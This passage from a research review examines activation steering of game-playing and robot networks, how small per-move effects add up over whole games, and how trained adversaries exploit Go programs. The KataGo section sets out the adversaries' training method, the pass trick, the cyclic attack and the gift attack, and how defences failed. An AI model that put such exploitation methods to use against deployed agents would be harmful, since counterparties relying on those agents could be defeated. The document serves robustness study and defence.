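Poupart and colleagues steered Maia-1500, a chess network that imitates players rated around 1500. They made one vector for each of three tactics: forks, pins and skewers. A fork attacks two pieces at once. A pin holds a piece in place because moving it would expose a more valuable one. A skewer attacks a valuable piece that must move and expose the piece behind it. They made each vector from 40 puzzles, with a reward of 1 for the solution and 0 for anything else, and set its strength to change the policy by 0.1.

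The score was the average log-probability of the solution in new puzzles. Each vector alone raised the score on its own tactic by an average of 0.403, which multiplies the probability by about 1.5. With all three vectors active, the average gain was 0.804, or a factor of about 2.2. For every tactic, adding the other two vectors increased the average gain by at least half. Fine-tuning did about equally well (0.807) but required storing 663,552 numbers, compared with 1,152 for the three vectors. Results were similar in Maia networks that imitate players rated 1100 and 1900.

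The three vectors are more effective together, but some of the gain comes from a stronger intervention. Combined, they changed the policy by 0.69, nearly seven times as much as one vector did. A fairer comparison would scale up a single vector until it also changed the policy by 0.69, but the paper doesn't include one.

The combined policy change of 0.69 also suggests that the three vectors have much in common. If they shifted the move probabilities in unrelated directions, their separate policy changes would add up to roughly 0.3. If they were all the same vector, combining them would triple its strength, and the total would be about 0.9, because policy change grows with the square of the strength. The actual figure is closer to 0.9. These estimates are rough, since the square rule holds only for small changes. Perhaps a good part of each vector just promotes forcing moves that win material,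 whichever tactic the puzzle features.

In that case, the experiment provides little evidence about combining conflicting preferences. Poupart and colleagues describe the three objectives as compatible. Someone who wanted a negotiator to be both tougher and more accommodating on delivery dates would need evidence from a test in which the objectives conflict.

The choice of layer also mattered. Vectors confined to the policy head made the solutions slightly less likely (a combined gain of −0.08), so the useful changes had to be made earlier, in the shared body.

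These results all come from single positions, and puzzle probability measures tactical preference rather than playing strength. Most positions in a game lack the winning tactic that every puzzle contains. A steered Maia would be more likely to play forks in those positions too, where a fork might lose a knight. A match of a few thousand games would show whether the benefit outweighs the damage, but the paper reports no chess games.

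### Football matches

Poupart and colleagues tested steering over entire matches in Google Research Football, a simulated game with full teams. They used four ready-made teams released by other researchers, each named for its style of play. The team they steered most, *group_pressure*, chases the ball and hardly passes. They rewarded completed passes and ran the matches as a closed-loop test against fixed opponents.

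The unsteered team completed 6.0 passes per match against a copy of itself. Steering raised that to 29.8, with a policy change of 0.12. A random vector with a similar policy change resulted in 5.6 completed passes, so the direction of the steering vector was responsible for the increase. The steered team attempted 64.0 passes per match instead of 12.8, but its completion rate stayed at about 47%.

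Meanwhile, the average goal difference fell from +0.2 to −0.4, but the data are too limited to conclude much from this. The averages appear to come from five matches per condition, and the steered team's goal difference had a standard deviation of 1.14 between matches, so the drop is only about one standard error from zero. Passing also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16.0 around the mean of 29.8. Different parts of the paper report averages for the unsteered team ranging from 1.8 to 9.0 completed passes.

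To test whether the effect depended on the opponent, the researchers learned a separate passing vector from matches against each of the other three teams, then tried every vector against all four. Each vector increased completed passes against every opponent, so this change in style carried over to opponents it wasn't learned from. The vector from the matches with the most passing worked best.

Steering toward winning may work differently. In a smaller experiment that rewarded goals, the vector came only from matches against a team called *defensive_passer*. Against that team, the average goal difference improved from −1.0 to +0.2. Against a copy of the steered team, it fell from +0.2 to −0.4. If these averages also come from five matches, each change is a little under two standard errors, so the evidence is weak. But the pattern is consistent with steering that exploits one opponent's weaknesses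 while doing worse against another, and a few hundred more matches would settle the question.

Steering could also reduce the behaviour that the reward was meant to increase. When the researchers steered *flank_pass*, a team that already passed well, towards more passing, its completed passes fell from 70.2 to 28.2 per match. That drop is more than four standard errors, making it one of the most secure results in the football experiments. A vector learned from the matches of a team that passed better caused a smaller drop, to 53.0. The researchers conclude that choosing the matches to learn from is a central difficulty.

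The effect of steering depends on a setting that controls how much a later pass counts in favour of earlier actions. Steering *group_pressure* produced 29.8 completed passes when the setting was low. At the highest value, which gives earlier actions full credit, it produced 7.2, about the same as no steering. Deciding how far back to assign credit should be harder in negotiation, because a concession may not bring a return for weeks, while a completed pass follows its cause within moments.

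The football results remove one doubt about the chess results, because the vectors clearly changed how a team played over a whole match. They don't show that the vectors made any team stronger, or how the steered teams would do against an opponent that adapts.

### Go networks

A brief search found no study that adds a steering vector to a Go network's activations. The best place to look for related interventions is probably Haoxing Du's 2023 work on how Leela Zero, an open-source Go program, handles ladders (capturing races that can run across the board). Other researchers have examined Go networks without changing their activations.

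*Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) trained linear probes on 10,000 games with human comments to predict, from a network's activations, which Go terms a commentator would use. Such a probe could supply a steering vector, but the experiment did not edit the activations. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) broke KataGo's estimate of who is winning into contributions from groups of stones, also without editing anything.

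*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) comes closest to an intervention. It describes small changes to a position that led many versions of KataGo to evaluate it dramatically differently, and it measures how the activations changed from layer to layer. Because the changes were made to the stones and not directly to the activations, the comparison shows how sensitive the network is to its input, on single positions and without search. It could still help someone choose a layer to steer.

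### Whole games of chess

The same brief search found no other board-game study like Karvonen's, in which a network plays whole games with a steering vector added. Experiments that steer Leela against safe play mainly concern how search affects a steered preference. The computation needed to play whole games can't fully explain the lack of such studies, because Sandmann and colleagues ran large tournaments to compare the playing strength of a Leela network at different depths. Each pair of players used 200 standard openings, and in the version without randomness, the full network played 6,400 games. Strength rose quickly with depth in the early and late layers and hardly at all in between.

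That tournament didn't use steering vectors, but the same design could test them. Entering one network several times with different steering strengths would give a rating for each strength, and 6,400 games is enough to detect differences of about 10 Elo points. The ratings wouldn't measure exploitability, though, because the entrants would still be fixed opponents.

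## How changes to single moves add up over a game

A tournament could show how much a steering vector helps or harms a player over whole games, but not how the effect built up. The same final score can come from forty slightly weak moves or from one terrible one, and predicting the result against a stronger opponent or in a longer game requires knowing which of the two happened.

### From one move to the final score

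The effect of steering splits exactly into contributions from single moves. Count a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected final score if the player makes move $a$ in position $s$ and the unsteered network then takes over for the rest of the game, and let $Q(s,\pi)$ be its average over the moves that strategy $\pi$ might choose. Then, over $T$ moves against a fixed opponent $\sigma$,

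$$V(\pi_\alpha,\sigma) - V(\pi_0,\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim \pi_\alpha}\big[\,Q(s_t,\pi_\alpha) - Q(s_t,\pi_0)\,\big]$$

Imagine a row of players, the first steered for no moves, the next for one move, and so on up to a player steered for the whole game. Neighbours differ in whether a single move is steered, and adding up the differences along the row gives the total effect of steering the whole game. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) uses the same argument for programs that copy an expert.

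A single-position test can estimate the bracketed term, but the formula uses that term's value in the positions the steered player reaches in its own games.

The sum can grow through steady drift, where nearly every move is a little worse than it would have been. If each move loses 0.002 of expected score, forty moves lose 0.08, or about 56 Elo points against an equal opponent. Tests on chess puzzles would probably not detect such small inaccuracies in quiet moves. The sum can also grow through rare decisive errors, where the bracketed term is close to zero on most moves and close to −1 on a few. Or the bracketed term may get worse as the game goes on, because earlier choices have led to positions unlike those in the network's training data.

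These losses don't simply add together, because the score can't fall below zero. For example, a player who has already blundered a queen can't lose much more through drift.

### Rare errors and the opponent's skill

Suppose steering makes a player choose a losing move 2% of the time, independently on each of 40 moves. The chance of at least one such move in a game is

$$1 - 0.98^{40} \approx 0.55$$

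If the opponent punishes only half of these errors, the rate of punished errors is 1% per move, and the chance of at least one punished error in 40 moves falls to $1 - 0.99^{40} \approx 0.33$. The table gives this chance for other error rates and opponents.

| Losing moves, as a share of all moves | Opponent punishes 10% | Opponent punishes 50% | Opponent punishes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 17% |
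| 2% | 8% | 33% | 52% |
| 5% | 18% | 64% | 84% |

How much a mistake affects the result depends on the opponent's skill. A steering vector that causes a losing move every fifty moves barely lowers the win rate against a beginner but lowers it sharply against a master. Karvonen's steered chess model played Stockfish at its lowest level, so his win rates could considerably understate this kind of damage. They could also understate the benefit of a vector that prevents blunders.

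*How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) provides some direct evidence on how often players exploit an advantage. Keren looked at positions at move 30 where White's expected score, calibrated on engine games, was 0.75. White averaged 0.81 when two copies of Stockfish set to 1500 Elo played on, but 0.64 in games between humans with similar nominal ratings on the website Lichess. The same advantage was clearly worth much more in the engine games, though the defenders differed as well as the attackers.

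Real errors aren't independent, which also affects how they add up over a game. Suppose three games in four are quiet and contain no losing moves, and the player errs on 8% of moves in the rest. The average error rate is still 2%, but only 24% of games contain a losing move. A single-position test that reports only the average can't distinguish this player from the one who errs in 55% of games.

### What one well-timed move is worth

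Keren mainly asked how much a chess cheat gains from a few engine moves. He set two copies of Stockfish to 1500 Elo and gave White a limited number of moves from Stockfish at 3190, which is stronger than the world champion. He averaged each result over a million games, with a standard error below 0.001.

| Help for White | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.515 |
| 1 move, at random | 0.512 |
| 5 moves, at random | 0.585 |
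| 1 move, when the gain passes a threshold | 0.656 |
| 1 move, timed against future chances | 0.705 |
| 2 moves, timed against future chances | 0.822 |

The threshold rule accepts help when the strong engine's move improves White's expected score by at least 0.205. The better rule also considers whether to save the help for later. It intervenes when

$$U(s_t) \ge V_\infty(s_t) + \theta$$

where $U$ is the estimated gain in the final score from helping now, $V_\infty$ is the estimated gain from waiting for the best later chance, and $\theta$ is a safety margin that Keren tuned. One move chosen in this way is worth about 140 Elo points, while one chosen at random is worth nothing measurable.

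The study replaces moves and doesn't edit activations, so it isn't a test of steering. A constant steering vector also acts on every move, not just at chosen moments. But the results do show that some moves affect the outcome of a game much more than others. Two vectors with the same average policy change could therefore differ in their effect by more than 100 Elo points if one altered mainly quiet moves and the other altered the few moves that decide games. A bad move at a critical moment could presumably lower Elo as much as a good one raises it, though Keren didn't test that.

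### Unfamiliar positions and the quadratic bound

Researchers in imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert from recorded examples, have long worried about errors that lead to more errors. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a bound on the extra cost that grows with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell give it in this form:

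$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \varepsilon T^2$$

$J$ is the total cost over $T$ steps, with each step costing between 0 and 1. The learner is $\hat\pi$, the expert is $\pi^*$, and $\varepsilon$ is how often the learner departs from the expert's action in situations that the expert reaches. The learner can first go wrong at any of the $T$ steps, with probability about $\varepsilon$ at each. After that it may be in a situation the expert never reaches, where nothing limits its error rate, so it may incur the full cost on each of up to $T$ remaining steps. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $T = 40$, the bound is $\varepsilon T^2 = 32$. If mistakes did not affect later steps, the expected cost would be $\varepsilon T = 0.8$. Ross and colleagues note that in some problems the cost does grow quadratically with $T$.

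We can apply the result to steering if we treat the unsteered network as the expert and the steered network as its imperfect copy. Then $\varepsilon$ is how often steering changes the move in positions from unsteered games, and a single-position test can measure it.

Chess, however, scores only the result of the game, not each move. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, write the older bound in terms of the range $R$ of the total payoff, so that the extra loss is at most on the order of $R\,T\varepsilon$. This is quadratic in $T$ only if $R$ grows with $T$. A chess game is worth one point however long it lasts, so the bound is linear, $1 \times 40 \times 0.02 = 0.8$. A negotiation over a single price is similar. Network defence may be closer to the quadratic case, because an intruder who gets in early can do damage every hour until someone notices.

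Ross and colleagues also show what happens if mistakes are recoverable. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The bound becomes

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\varepsilon$$

provided that $\varepsilon$ now refers to the situations the learner reaches. In chess, $u$ depends on the opponent, since a lost knight may cost very little against a beginner and the whole game against a master.

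Foster and colleagues then showed that a different training objective, the logarithmic loss, can remove the dependence on task length, provided the total payoff stays within a fixed range and the learner can represent the expert. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, their learners did as well on long tasks as on short ones, or slightly better. But their result concerns errors that shrink as the learner sees more examples, whereas a steering vector changes the original network permanently, and more examples don't make that change smaller. Experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) suggest that a lasting mismatch like this, rather than a shortage of data, may be the main reason errors grow with length.

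How fast errors grow also depends on the type of action. According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task when actions are continuous, as in robot control, even in systems that seem benign. When actions are chosen from a finite set, such as chess moves or words, errors grow at most polynomially. Robot experiments may therefore make the danger for board games look greater than it is.

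Suppose a steered player errs on 2% of moves until its first error and on 10% afterwards, because the positions are now unfamiliar. Over 40 moves it makes 1.8 errors on average, instead of the 0.8 it would make if the rate stayed at 2%. Doubling the game from 20 moves to 40 multiplies the errors by about 2.7, whereas linear growth would double them and quadratic growth would quadruple them. No experiment has measured these two rates for a steered chess network. Karvonen's unsteered models played poorly after random openings, which suggests that unfamiliar positions can make play much worse, although imitation of weak players may explain part of the drop.

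Policy change gives a bound that is better suited to steering. KL divergences add up along a game, so if the average policy change per move is $\kappa$ in the unsteered player's games against some opponent, the total over whole games is $T\kappa$. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then limits the change in expected score:

$$\big|V(\pi_\alpha,\sigma) - V(\pi_0,\sigma)\big| \le \sqrt{T\kappa/2}$$

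To guarantee that the result changes by no more than 0.1 over 40 moves, $\kappa$ must be at most 0.0005. Poupart and colleagues used a policy change of 0.1 for each of their chess vectors, 200 times as much. At that value the bound is 1.4, which is more than the difference between winning and losing. So when steering is strong enough to be useful, the bound doesn't rule out any effect, from none to a disastrous one, and researchers have to play games to measure it.

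### Adjusting the strength as the task goes on

Robotics has better evidence than board games on how changes accumulate, because its researchers routinely let steered networks finish whole tasks. Lee (2026), in *Diffeomorphic Hidden-State Steering*, disturbed the activations of a network controlling a simulated robot arm, either at the first step only or at every step. In a task called Square, the arm succeeded 80.3% of the time after a single disturbance, about the same as with none, and 47.7% of the time when it was disturbed at every step. In another task, Can, the figures were 92.7% and 59.3%. Disturbances along directions in which the activations normally vary little did much less harm, even at every step. Disturbing only the first step would have shown almost no difference between the two kinds of direction.

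Unlike Lee's random disturbances, a steering vector pushes in the same direction every time. But the network's failure to recover from repeated disturbances fits what *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) finds in robot policies trained by imitation. They often amplify a single wrong action, and the paper concludes that recovery needs explicit training. The same could be true of chess networks trained on human games. Networks that learn by self-play are at least trained on positions that follow their own mistakes.

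If the effect of steering depends on the situation, then adjusting its strength along the way should help. Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tried this on networks that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. They chose ten neurons related to motion and set their activations directly, instead of adding a vector. Their simpler controller compares a measurement, such as the arm's speed, with a target, and sets the strength from the error $e_t$:

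$$\alpha_t = K_P\,e_t + K_I\,S_t + K_D\,\Delta_t$$

Here $S_t$ is the sum of all the errors so far, and $\Delta_t$ is the change in the error since the previous step. The three constants, called gains, set how much each term counts. Engineers call this a PID controller. The other controller is a small network that learned by trial and error, with rewards for both the steered behaviour and finishing the task. The table shows the results of trying to make the arm move faster. LIBERO and BridgeData are collections of manipulation tasks, and the LIBERO figures are averages over four groups of tasks.

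| Steering | LIBERO speed (cm/s) | LIBERO success (%) | BridgeData speed (cm/s) | BridgeData success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | 71.4 | 16.9 | 40.0 |
| Fixed, strength 20 | 12.3 | 1.8 | 25.2 | 14.9 |
| PID controller | 14.3 | 72.5 | 18.9 | 45.8 |
| Learned controller | 14.2 | 76.1 | 21.4 | 48.9 |

In the LIBERO tests, the arm moved no faster under either controller than without steering, although Babu and colleagues present the results as a better trade-off between steering and success. The controllers seem to have kept the success rate up mainly by hardly steering. A fixed strength of 5 did just as well, with a speed of 14.4 cm/s and a success rate of 71.6%. The results were similar when the goal was to raise the arm's height. Strong fixed steering cut success to 27.4%, while the controllers kept it at 71% and 73.9% but barely changed the average height. The BridgeData results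 are better evidence, because there the learned controller raised both speed and success.

Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026) got clearer results with eight simulated quadrotor drones in *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*. A small controller network edited selected features inside the frozen flight network at every step. The drones had to follow a prescribed velocity in one task and fly in square formations in the other. Das and colleagues tested each method in the same 1,000 environments per task.

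| Steering | Velocity error (m/s) | Collision-free (%) | Formation error | Collision-free (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.322 | 99.0 | 0.280 | 99.5 |
| Fixed vector | 0.305 | 99.0 | 0.466 | 22.3 |
| Adjusted, adding only | 0.129 | 80.6 | 0.096 | 76.4 |
| Adjusted, adding and scaling | 0.085 | 98.7 | 0.086 | 98.5 |

Das and colleagues conclude that small edits compound over a flight into large changes in behaviour. So accumulation can also make steering work. Feedback alone doesn't explain the improvement, because another method that adjusted its edits to the situation, but didn't learn from how flights turned out, reduced the velocity error only to 0.294. The successful controller was trained on whole flights, with penalties for crashing.

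In the row for adding alone, adjusting the added amounts produced most of the desired behaviour but caused many more collisions. The drones avoided these extra collisions only when the controller could also scale features. Activation steering also works by addition, so it could have similar side effects.

### When the environment is an opponent

Neither of these control experiments includes an opponent. Wind may push a drone off course, but the wind doesn't depend on how the controller works. In a chess game or a negotiation, the other side can learn how the controller reacts and then provoke the reaction it wants.

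A chess player could be steered to capture pieces more often by a PID controller that raises the steering strength whenever captures fall short of a target. If the opponent avoids exchanges for a while, the shortfall builds up in the controller's accumulated-error term. With the gains that Babu and colleagues chose, an error that stayed at 1 all game would raise the strength from 4.5 on the first move to their cap of 20 by move 32. The opponent could then offer a pawn whose capture loses the game. A fixed vector would at least not have become stronger in response to the opponent's play.

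The controller and the network together form a single strategy, so an adaptive opponent can look for a best response to the combination. A controller that measures a habit and holds it at a target level, as in the capture example, preserves what the opponent wants to exploit. A controller that measures results and weakens the steering after bad ones could drop a harmful habit, though perhaps too late in a game that one mistake can decide.

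Capping the policy change would be safer than capping the steering strength. Before each move, the program can compute the KL divergence and reduce the strength until the divergence is at most $\kappa$. If the cap holds in every position, the bound $\sqrt{T\kappa/2}$ applies to every opponent, including a best response, because no opponent can reach a position where the change exceeds the cap. But a useful guarantee still needs a cap near 0.0005, which leaves little room to steer. With a looser cap, researchers would need trained adversaries to test the controlled agent's robustness.

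### How many games it takes

The results of single games vary so much that small effects need long matches. If a game has no draws and the players are equal, its result has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the average over $n$ games has a standard error of

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}}$$

For 400 games, the standard error of the score is 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. Near an even score, one Elo point is worth about 0.00144 of expected score, so the standard error is about 17 Elo points, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 34 points in each direction. A 400-game match that ends level is therefore consistent with a steering vector that lowers or raises playing strength by 30 Elo points.

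If half the games are drawn, the standard error falls to about 1.8 percentage points, or 12 Elo. Comparing two separate matches increases the error. If the steered and unsteered players each play 400 games against Stockfish without draws, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. Playing the steered network directly against the original avoids this increase, but measures performance against only that opponent.

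A true effect of two standard errors is also too small to detect reliably, because the measured effect will fall below two standard errors about half the time. The following numbers of games give an 80% chance of detecting a gain at the usual 5% significance level in a direct match without draws.

| True gain (Elo) | Expected score | Games needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.514 | 9,500 |
| 20 | 0.529 | 2,400 |
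| 50 | 0.571 | 380 |
| 100 | 0.640 | 100 |

By this standard, the football matches played under steering, about five per condition, could reveal only very large changes in results. Robot experiments face the same problem. Lee compared two steering methods on 300 pairs of episodes with matching starting conditions and random seeds, and found success rates of 50.3% and 44.0%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.0 to 12.7 points, even though matching pairs usually reduces noise. Chess researchers can match games similarly by playing each opening twice, with colours reversed the second time.

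If a steered network makes no losing move in $n$ independent positions, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is roughly $3/n$. After 3,000 such positions the rate could still be 0.1%, in which case about 4% of 40-move games would contain a losing move. The positions should come from the steered network's own games against an opponent of the relevant strength, because a sample of the unsteered network's games, however large, will miss blunders that occur only in positions the unsteered network never reaches.

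## How an opponent finds and uses the weaknesses of a steered agent

A sample of ordinary positions will usually miss a mistake that a program makes once in ten thousand moves, but an opponent who knows about the mistake can provoke it in every game. The clearest evidence comes from Go, where researchers have trained programs whose only real skill is beating one particular stronger program. The programs they targeted were ordinary, unsteered networks, so applying the result to steered agents requires several more inferences, some of which are still guesses.

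### Training an adversary

Wang, Gleave and colleagues describe the best-known attack, against KataGo, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They gave the attacker what they call grey-box access, meaning it could feed any position to KataGo's network and read the outputs, but couldn't see the weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access. During a game the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

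The adversary's training resembles AlphaZero's self-play, except that its opponent is KataGo, which never changes. The adversary learns only from its own moves, because the aim is to beat KataGo, not to imitate it. When the adversary looks ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An ordinary program predicts its opponent's replies with its own network, so it would never plan to exploit a mistake that only KataGo makes.

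The adversary starts with random weights and at first loses nearly every game. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it first against an early, weak version of KataGo and switched to a stronger version whenever the adversary's win rate passed a threshold. Later they also let KataGo search more. The trained adversary approximates a best response to KataGo.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after 20 GPU-days of training (0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo). It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A Go game ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules that KataGo trained with, an empty area counts for a player only if no enemy stones stand in it. KataGo would pass while a few of the adversary's stones were still in its largest area. A human would regard those stones as dead, but under these rules they kept the area from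 counting for KataGo, so the adversary then passed too and won.

Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a rule that stops KataGo from passing until a pass can no longer affect the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games. The researchers trained a new adversary against KataGo with the rule in place, and it found a weakness that was much harder to fix.

### The cyclic attack

A player captures a connected group of stones by filling its last liberty, the last empty point next to it. In the cyclic attack, the adversary gets KataGo to surround a small group of the adversary's stones with a large ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties one at a time. KataGo could usually save the ring if it responded early enough, but it plays elsewhere. In a typical lost game, KataGo's value head estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the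 game, often until one move before the capture.

The adversary won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. It won 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, which Wang and colleagues estimate makes KataGo much stronger than any human. At ten million visits per move, the adversary won 72%, though over only 50 games. The adversary loses to amateurs, so it didn't beat KataGo by being better at Go overall.

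KataGo isn't the only agent vulnerable to this kind of attack. Wang and colleagues report that Timbers and colleagues used a similar method to beat a replica of AlphaZero in 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when it searched with 800 visits.

People can learn the cyclic attack too. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, with no computer help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat virtually anyone. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) adds that other strong programs, including Leela Zero and Fine Art, misjudge similar rings. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* advises human players to start filling liberties even if the race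 looks hopeless, because the program will probably spend its moves on small gains elsewhere.

The same article reports a hypothesis from David Wu, KataGo's creator, that KataGo may have learned a way of counting liberties that works when a group branches like a tree but fails when it closes into a loop. Loops are rare in normal games, so a faulty count would almost never have hurt KataGo's play in training.

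### Three defences

Tseng and colleagues tested three ways of removing the weakness. Wu had been using one of them since December 2022, by starting a small share of KataGo's self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions with rings on the board. The resulting networks stopped losing to the original adversary. But Tseng and colleagues then trained that adversary further against a defended network, with 8% as much computing as the defence had used, and its win rate went from 0% back up to 92%.

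Another experiment was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained with 18% of its games against the latest adversary, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. With a little search, the defended KataGo usually beat every adversary it had already met, but new adversaries still beat it.

The last defence was to replace KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The new program reached roughly top-human strength but had the same weakness.

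The table shows how newly trained adversaries performed against each defence. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman at about 64 visits. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same work by the research group FAR.AI.

| Defended program | New attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
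| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, last adversary of the race | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, separate adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

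The May 2024 result is the most striking. The network lost more than half its games to a variant of an attack that a novice can learn to avoid, even though it had trained on ring positions for well over a year and was using about a thousand times the search it needs to outplay people.

The gift attack is the only one in the table that doesn't use a ring. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, as if it could then take one back, but the recapture is illegal because it would repeat an earlier board position. As a result, one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life.

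The defences helped somewhat, as the separate adversary in the arms-race experiment was ineffective at high visit counts and attacks generally needed more computation than before. *Iterated adversarial training*, the project's page on these games, describes how this adversary leads KataGo to form pairs of stones with a gap between them, an efficient shape in normal play. These pairs later join into a ring. Human players find the differences between such rings minor, but the networks seem to learn each variety more or less separately.

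Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, got a more hopeful result by mixing the two designs. On 24 recorded games by the original adversary, their measure of how likely the attack was to succeed fell from 70.44% for a convolutional network to 23.91% for the mixed one. But they didn't train a new adversary against the mixed network, and every defence above looked good until someone trained a new adversary against it.

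Tseng and colleagues suspected that self-play caused the vulnerability. Ju and colleagues instead trained both networks on a million games between strong human players, and the convolutional network was still highly vulnerable, so self-play can't be the whole explanation. A lack of examples is a more likely explanation, since humans rarely build such rings of stones either. Agents trained on human text may have a similar weakness if some tactics a counterparty could use are just as rare in that text.

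### Go programs in 2026

KataGo is now moving to transformers too. Its May 2026 release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, list experimental support for training them, though the playing engine couldn't run them yet. AI Sensei, a company that sells game analysis, has since announced that KataGo has released transformer networks and that they misread complicated fights less often. Neither announcement mentions a test against new adversaries, though the vision transformer's losses are a good reason to run one.

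In July 2026 the top-ranked human player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in a match where he started each game with two extra stones. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that many experts had thought he would be doing well to win even one game. Shin had spent months studying KataGo, but the published accounts describe strong conventional play and mention no cyclic attack. Three games with a head start are weak evidence of the gap in strength between them, and Shin said he couldn't be confident of winning consistently on the same terms.

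### From Go to a steered network

A steered network chooses its moves with different probabilities, so in a robustness test it counts as a new player. If someone added a vector to KataGo's activations, the earlier test results would describe only the unsteered program, even if that program had passed every test.

The only general guarantee comes from capping the policy change at $\kappa$ per move. Steering can then raise exploitability by at most $\sqrt{T\kappa/2}$, which is also the bound on the change in expected score. At the strengths that Poupart and colleagues used for chess tactics, this bound is too loose to exclude any increase in exploitability, so the earlier tests provide no guarantee either.

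The ban on early passing in KataGo is the closest thing to an actual test. Like steering, it changed the program's choices at run time without changing the weights. In 1,000 games without search against the original, KataGo with the ban won 456, making it about 30 Elo points weaker. Against the first adversary, the ban raised KataGo's win rate from 0.1% to 100%. So a run-time change that hardly affects measured strength can completely change the result against a particular opponent. The ban was an improvement, and its designers knew exactly which mistake they were preventing. Someone who steers a network to attack more, for example, doesn't know what else the vector will do.

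A steering vector might open new weaknesses in an agent, but this is conjecture. Wang and colleagues found that attacks on one training stage of KataGo often failed against another, and they suggest that different stages have their own weaknesses. Those networks have different weights, and thousands of hours of training separate some of them. A vector is a much smaller edit, but it acts in every position, including those where nobody has examined its effect.

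Steering could also fix a weakness. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on a ring of stones with its activations on an almost identical position where the ring was broken. The activations differed sharply in a few channels at layer 26, and training on ring positions changed the same channels. A vector confined to those channels might make KataGo defend its rings, but nobody seems to have tried this, and a newly trained adversary might find a ring that the vector doesn't affect.

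A constant vector pushes the agent in the same direction in every game, which makes the habit easy to detect even if the agent's moves are no less random. Suppose an opponent can compute the move probabilities of both the steered and unsteered networks and wants to know which one it is facing. If the agent samples its moves from those probabilities, each observed move adds about $\kappa$, on average, to the log odds of the right answer. Going from even odds to 20 to 1 requires an increase of $\ln 20 \approx 3$. With a policy change of $\kappa = 0.1$ per move, the opponent needs about 30 moves, which is less than one game. With a change of 0.0005, it needs about 6,000.

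An opponent who detects a habit in an agent's play can usually profit from it only if the habit includes mistakes. In chess and Go, both sides can see the whole board, so a player who announced every move in advance would lose nothing by it if the moves were good enough. Still, knowing which moves a program tends to choose can be useful even when those moves are sound. In the second game of Shin's match, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, KataGo chose one of the long opening sequences that Go programs have made popular. Shin followed it for more than 50 moves without an error, by which time a quarter of the board was settled and Shin had fewer chances left to make a mistake.

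Neither Karvonen nor Poupart and colleagues trained an opponent against their steered players, so nobody appears to have measured how exploitable a steered board-game agent is. A simple experiment would be to freeze two copies of a network, one with the steering vector and one without, train an adversary against each for the same time, and then play both adversaries against both networks. If the adversary trained on the steered network beats it but fails against the original, the vector has probably created a weakness. If each adversary beats both networks equally easily, the networks probably share a weakness that existed before steering.

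A third frozen network, steered with a random vector that causes the same policy change, would show whether the direction matters or any disturbance does the same damage. It would also make sense to train several adversaries against each network, because some adversaries in the arms race got stuck on poor attacks against a program that later proved beatable. The attack on early passing took only 20 days on one graphics card, so at least a version of the experiment without search should be feasible.

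Before training an opponent, researchers can look for weaknesses with methods that need less compute. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, a method that, without training an opponent, searches for a varied set of situations in which an agent does badly. It could find positions where a steering vector causes blunders, but it wouldn't show whether an opponent could bring those positions about, which takes a closed-loop test with an adaptive opponent.

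### Who gets to practise

One objection is that real counterparties, such as a supplier who meets a purchasing agent twice a year, seldom get the chance to find and use an agent's weaknesses this way. The cyclic adversary took about 2,200 GPU-days to train, or six years on a single card.

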